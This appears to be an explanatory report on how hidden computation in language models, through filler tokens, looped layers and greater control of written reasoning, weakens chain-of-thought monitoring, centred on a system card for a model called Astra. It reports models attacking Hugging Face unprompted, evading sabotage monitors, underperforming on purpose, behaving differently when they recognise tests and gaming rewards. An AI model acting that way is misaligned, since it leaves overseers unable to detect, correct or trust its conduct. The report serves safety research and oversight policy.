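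With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of these tokens were the same as, or similar to, a word that ended up within ten places of their position, even in the earliest rounds. The model was mostly passing on guesses about its own text. Another model that checked the finished outputs for signs of particular behaviour also did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. That test is less informative about diffusion because long answers fill many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes one after another like an ordinary model.

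The finished text still doesn't show every step or the order in which the model wrote them. Engels and colleagues asked a model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. The model first wrote 9, then corrected it to 8 after filling in the reasoning further along the canvas. Someone reading from left to right would think the answer came first. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it. The 3 was a necessary step, but it is visible only in the intermediate rounds.

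Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a deep model because its vectors are not tokens, and they expect methods for reading hidden states to work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues partly agree. They attribute their result to specific choices, especially a design that pulls the vectors towards those of real words, and they warn that heavy training on final answers could make a similar model much more opaque. A company can't predict such a favourable result by applying a rule before training, or assume after measuring one finished model that the next will be the same.

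### What is known about Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model but would make less of its thinking visible. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, only part of the model uses it.

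In reply to this report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI has therefore come close to confirming the report, but it has not said which layers repeat or how often.

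If the figure is right and covers every unreadable path, Astra is very different from Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer, whose opaque paths grow with every step. It would still have to write down most of a long argument. But a factor of two can be a large change for one generation of models. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling would deepen models by about 22% a year, which would double their depth over the three and a half years since GPT-4. Open-weight models have deepened more slowly. If OpenAI's did too, its models just before Astra may have been only as deep as GPT-4, or shallower, and Astra could be two or three times as deep.

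The phrase "depth of the computation graph" is also ambiguous. It could mean the depth of one forward pass or the longest unreadable path through a whole answer. A full-bandwidth transformer has the same depth per forward pass as a standard one, so a per-pass figure would not reveal hidden feedback from one token to the next. No report suggests that Astra has such feedback, but a figure for the longest unreadable path through a whole answer would show whether it does.

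Pachocki promised more details of the architecture. A week after the report, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, called the accounts of Astra's design rumours, and in November Sheffield and colleagues were still relying on press reports. Researchers also disagree about whether looping has anything to do with Astra's shorter written reasoning.

In the same reply, quoted in *Astra* (Reece, 2026), Pachocki wrote that the monitoring of written reasoning was getting weaker anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". On 10 November, OpenAI published a study of those reasons, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). It reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when they have become better at predicting text, and also after some changes to their architecture. The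 architectural finding supports the idea that design affects how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, though it doesn't establish that Astra loops its layers. The finding about prediction matters even for models that never loop, because a standard transformer can learn to fit more of a problem into the layers it already has.

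## What hidden computation means for oversight

A model's written reasoning can show why it acted, which its actions alone often don't. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Kahn cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, who said the models' chains of thought were one of the few ways to piece together what had happened. Investigators can rely on chains of thought only if models have to write down the steps that matter.

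### Why hard tasks leave a written record

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, gives the main argument that people can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought. A hard task, such as planning a long cyberattack, takes more steps in a row than fit into one forward pass, so a standard transformer has to write part of its reasoning as text. People can usually follow that text because the model learned to write from human text.

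On easier tasks, the model could answer without writing out its reasoning, so overseers can read that reasoning only if the model tends to write it out anyway. Training can weaken this tendency, which is one reason the paper calls the opportunity for oversight fragile.

With filler tokens, a model can do slightly harder tasks before it has to write out its reasoning. In Greenblatt's tests, filler lengthened a model's time horizon by at most about 30%. Filler doesn't affect the rest of the argument, because it adds no serial steps.

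Designs like Coconut or the full-bandwidth transformer allow serial hidden computation, so much of the work on even the hardest task might leave no readable trace.

The argument can also fail if models learn to choose what their reasoning reveals. Neither filler nor a new architecture is necessary for that.

### A hidden side condition

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether filler could help a model do something that readers of its output would not see. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 four-digit multiplications and told it to withhold the answer whenever the correct product met an arithmetic condition. The model had to check the condition without writing anything down.

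The easiest condition was that the product was odd. Without filler, Opus 4.5 withheld the answer in 33.5% of the cases where it should have, and with a count to 100 as filler, it did so in 44.5%. Filler did not significantly help on two harder conditions, where the model succeeded in at most 10% of cases. The side task did not reduce its accuracy on the main task, multiplication, in the other problems. Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the easiest condition, but its multiplication became much worse. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut.

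The easiest condition doesn't require computing the product. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so the model could have checked only the last digit of each. Even with filler, the model missed more than half of the cases. The researchers supplied the side condition and the filler. They present the result as a capability and don't claim that filler would get a model past a monitor in a realistic setting.

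In real use, a model would have to write its own filler, and an overseer would easily notice a hundred dots. Wordy reasoning would provide as many extra token positions and look normal. But attempts to train a model to hide computation in such text have failed so far, because Qwen3-235B learned easier ways to earn the reward.

### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, provides the most detailed public evidence on how well overseers can monitor a leading model. In the basic tests, a second model received Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer.

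The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and flags 10% of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

When the monitor was given only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When both models wrote at length, the gap largely closed in several tests but not in two others. In those two, the researchers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of the change.

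The monitor did better on Astra when it saw only actions, although OpenAI attributes some of that improvement to flaws in the tests. When it saw both actions and reasoning, it again did worse at most lengths.

The table gives some of the card's other results. The UK AI Security Institute ran two of the tests.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction about how to write its reasoning (OpenAI, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
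| Follows such an instruction (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on competition maths without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor detects from the reasoning, after an instruction to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The first two rows measure how well models can control their written reasoning. A typical instruction is to use only lowercase letters while working on a science question. GPT-5.5 followed such instructions in only 1.7% of traces of the length in the first row. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had described weak control as reassuring, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning either. However, *The First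 Few Tokens Matter* (2026) points out that researchers have not yet established whether models with more control are harder to monitor.

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which asked for an official's name. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then gave the correct name. The text was as irrelevant to the question as a row of dots. Writing it may not have helped, since the model may have been able to recall the name immediately.

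The third row is most relevant to the argument from hard tasks. Astra's time horizon without written reasoning was almost nine times as long as Sol's, a far larger difference than Greenblatt measured from filler or repeated questions. The UK institute had little time for testing and warns that the figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. It did not test whether Astra gets past monitors.

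### When the model has orders to hide

For many of the most worrying results, OpenAI told the model to misbehave and avoid detection, so they show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary of the card, stresses this limitation and adds that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

In simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own systems, Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that were given only the model's reasoning. A sensitive monitor that was also given the model's actions caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well because it sometimes failed to give an attempt the highest priority, the level that alerts the security team.

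Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost no deliberate wrong answers from either model, even with access to the whole record. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch this behaviour reliably.

OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning detected every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned that such a monitor existed, without instructing Astra to hide, the monitor's detection rate fell substantially. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack. The same kind of mention made no difference in the test of deliberate wrong answers, so the effect is not general.

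OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. It gave the model a programming task and a secret maths problem that would normally take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve such problems alongside the programming, but a monitor with full access always detected the maths. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

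That is what one would expect from Korbak and colleagues' argument, but the limit may be less sharp than it appeared in the test. The monitor was looking for maths, which is easy to notice in a programming task. In other tasks, a written step could serve a hidden aim and still look like part of the assigned work.

The fall in monitorability also weakens some of the evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. Astra received fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol in simulated coding tasks, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI searched the models' reasoning for signs of such recognition and found them in 9.6% of Astra's attempts, compared with 2.8% of Sol's. When it excluded the tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. However, the absence of such signs is weaker evidence when a model writes less.

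### The dispute over the cause

News that Astra repeats some of its layers had alarmed researchers two days before the card appeared. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. He was most concerned that developers could increase the repetition until a model reasons almost entirely in hidden states. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, made a similar point to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Kahn, he told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications.

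Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper, was working at OpenAI by then. He attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in the model's intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the written reasoning.

OpenAI's published evidence supports part of this. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the increase. Pachocki and colleagues report in the company's November study that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control.

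Some architectural changes improve what models can do without written reasoning, so the repeated layers may have contributed to Astra's much longer time horizon. Testing a version of Astra without those layers could show whether they did, but only OpenAI can run that test.

Greenblatt and Kokotajlo worried mainly about future models, while Korbak was explaining Astra's results. He also wanted the leading companies to commit to never training a large recurrent model. If he is right about Astra, banning recurrence would prevent the worst case but not stop the present decline. Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as their intelligence increases.

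In contrast, Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, concluded from the same trend that readable reasoning was always going to be too fragile to support safety in the long term, and that companies should not make it a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that nobody should break a useful method early just because it will fail eventually, especially without a replacement. Pachocki (2026) takes a position between the two in *An Alien Mind*, accepting that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is shrinking but still treating its preservation as a central aim. Achiam's warning is a good reason to develop other methods, but not to give up on written reasoning, given how much investigators learned from it after the attack on Hugging Face.

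London and Kanade, who proved what pause tokens can add, consider the risk from such tokens limited. Their proofs support this in one respect, since no polynomial number of blank tokens takes a transformer beyond the class TC0. But TC0 is defined by how the work grows as problems get longer, so an overseer can't infer from it how much a particular 60-layer model can do on a problem of ordinary size. Astra's results suggest that this amount is growing quickly.

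### Measuring what models can do without writing

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a safety argument in two parts. A developer would first show that its model lacks dangerous abilities when it can't write out its reasoning, then show that monitors can detect any dangerous abilities the model gains when it can.

The first part would detect a gain from filler, repeated layers or better text prediction, even if no one knew which was responsible. But a test that demands an immediate answer can underestimate models that do better with filler, and it could miss nearly everything that a model like Coconut can do, because such a model needs hidden steps before its answer. A model that underperforms on purpose would also pass.

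Most published time horizons are for mathematics. A model that can solve a maths problem that takes a person half an hour, without writing out its reasoning, can't necessarily plan sabotage that would take a person just as long to plan. A safety argument would therefore need tests on dangerous tasks.

OpenAI published the UK institute's figures for Astra. OpenAI's November study relates models' ability without written reasoning to their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. On 5 December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, called on all leading developers to publish the same comparison. But outsiders can't easily check the result for Astra because OpenAI has no plans to offer the mode that switches reasoning off.

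Developers can also test monitors directly, as OpenAI did with Astra. This catches failures that a test of ability would miss, such as reasoning that is long but misleading. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets in April. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak was pleased that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability in their system cards.

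A contributor to the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that such tests would overestimate safety if companies relied on them alone, and suggests combining them with a commitment on architecture. ("Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in hidden states.) Astra's results partly support this. When OpenAI asked the model to be less monitorable, monitors caught less of its cheating on a coding test. Astra could not make itself more monitorable on request, which is mildly reassuring because it means the model probably can't fake a high score. But a model that is open during a test could still be less open afterwards.

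### Reporting depth before training

Developers can test a finished model only after paying to train it. Sheffield and colleagues want them to report opaque serial depth, partly because it can be calculated from the design before training. In the related *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to share evidence about how their architectures and training methods affect monitorability.

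A depth figure would immediately reveal a design like Coconut or the full-bandwidth transformer. But a low figure can't show that a model is easy to monitor, because it would reveal almost nothing about filler and nothing about how well the model uses its layers or controls its words. If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, yet Astra's time horizon without written reasoning was almost nine times that of the model just before it.

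A model's depth can also be a poor guide to the skills it learned from another model. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow model trained on the outputs of a deep one might pick up skills it could not have learned by itself, such as hiding messages in its reasoning. They suggest that companies disclose when they train models this way.

Companies have done little of this so far. Pachocki's figure is rough, and OpenAI has not explained how it arrived at it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends architectures that need written reasoning for serial steps, other things being equal, until researchers can get similar insight from a model's internal states. The recommendation is close to what Kokotajlo asked for, but it sets no numerical limit.

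### Reading internal states and training for openness

Reading internal states is the only one of these responses that could reveal the content of hidden computation. Brauer and colleagues' procedure recovered most of the intermediate values at filler positions in two open models. Baherwani and colleagues conclude from their probes that monitoring internal states could detect computation that leaves no trace in the text.

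Both results come from small problems with known answers, so it is unclear whether such monitors would detect a plan to deceive someone. Outside overseers would also need access to the weights or to the developer's readings. OpenAI lists monitoring of internal states among the alternatives it is investigating, so such monitoring is not yet a substitute for reading Astra's text.

Developers might also train models to reason more openly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that additional training largely restored monitorability in models that researchers had deliberately made harder to read. The training also helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three safety benchmarks. However, a model might learn to write whatever satisfies the monitor, so the training has to avoid giving it more control over how readable its reasoning is. Even if the training works, it can't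 force a model to write down steps that it no longer needs to write.

### What developers and regulators require

Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers in 2025 to measure monitorability and report the results. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the European Union's code of practice turns such reporting into a filing to the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. A filing would inform the regulator, but it would not by itself set a minimum standard.

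Outsiders may also see less of a model's reasoning than the developer does. When the UK institute tested Astra, it received summaries of the reasoning through the ordinary user interface. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. The institute warned that such gaps could undermine monitoring by anyone who has to rely on the summaries.

OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is.
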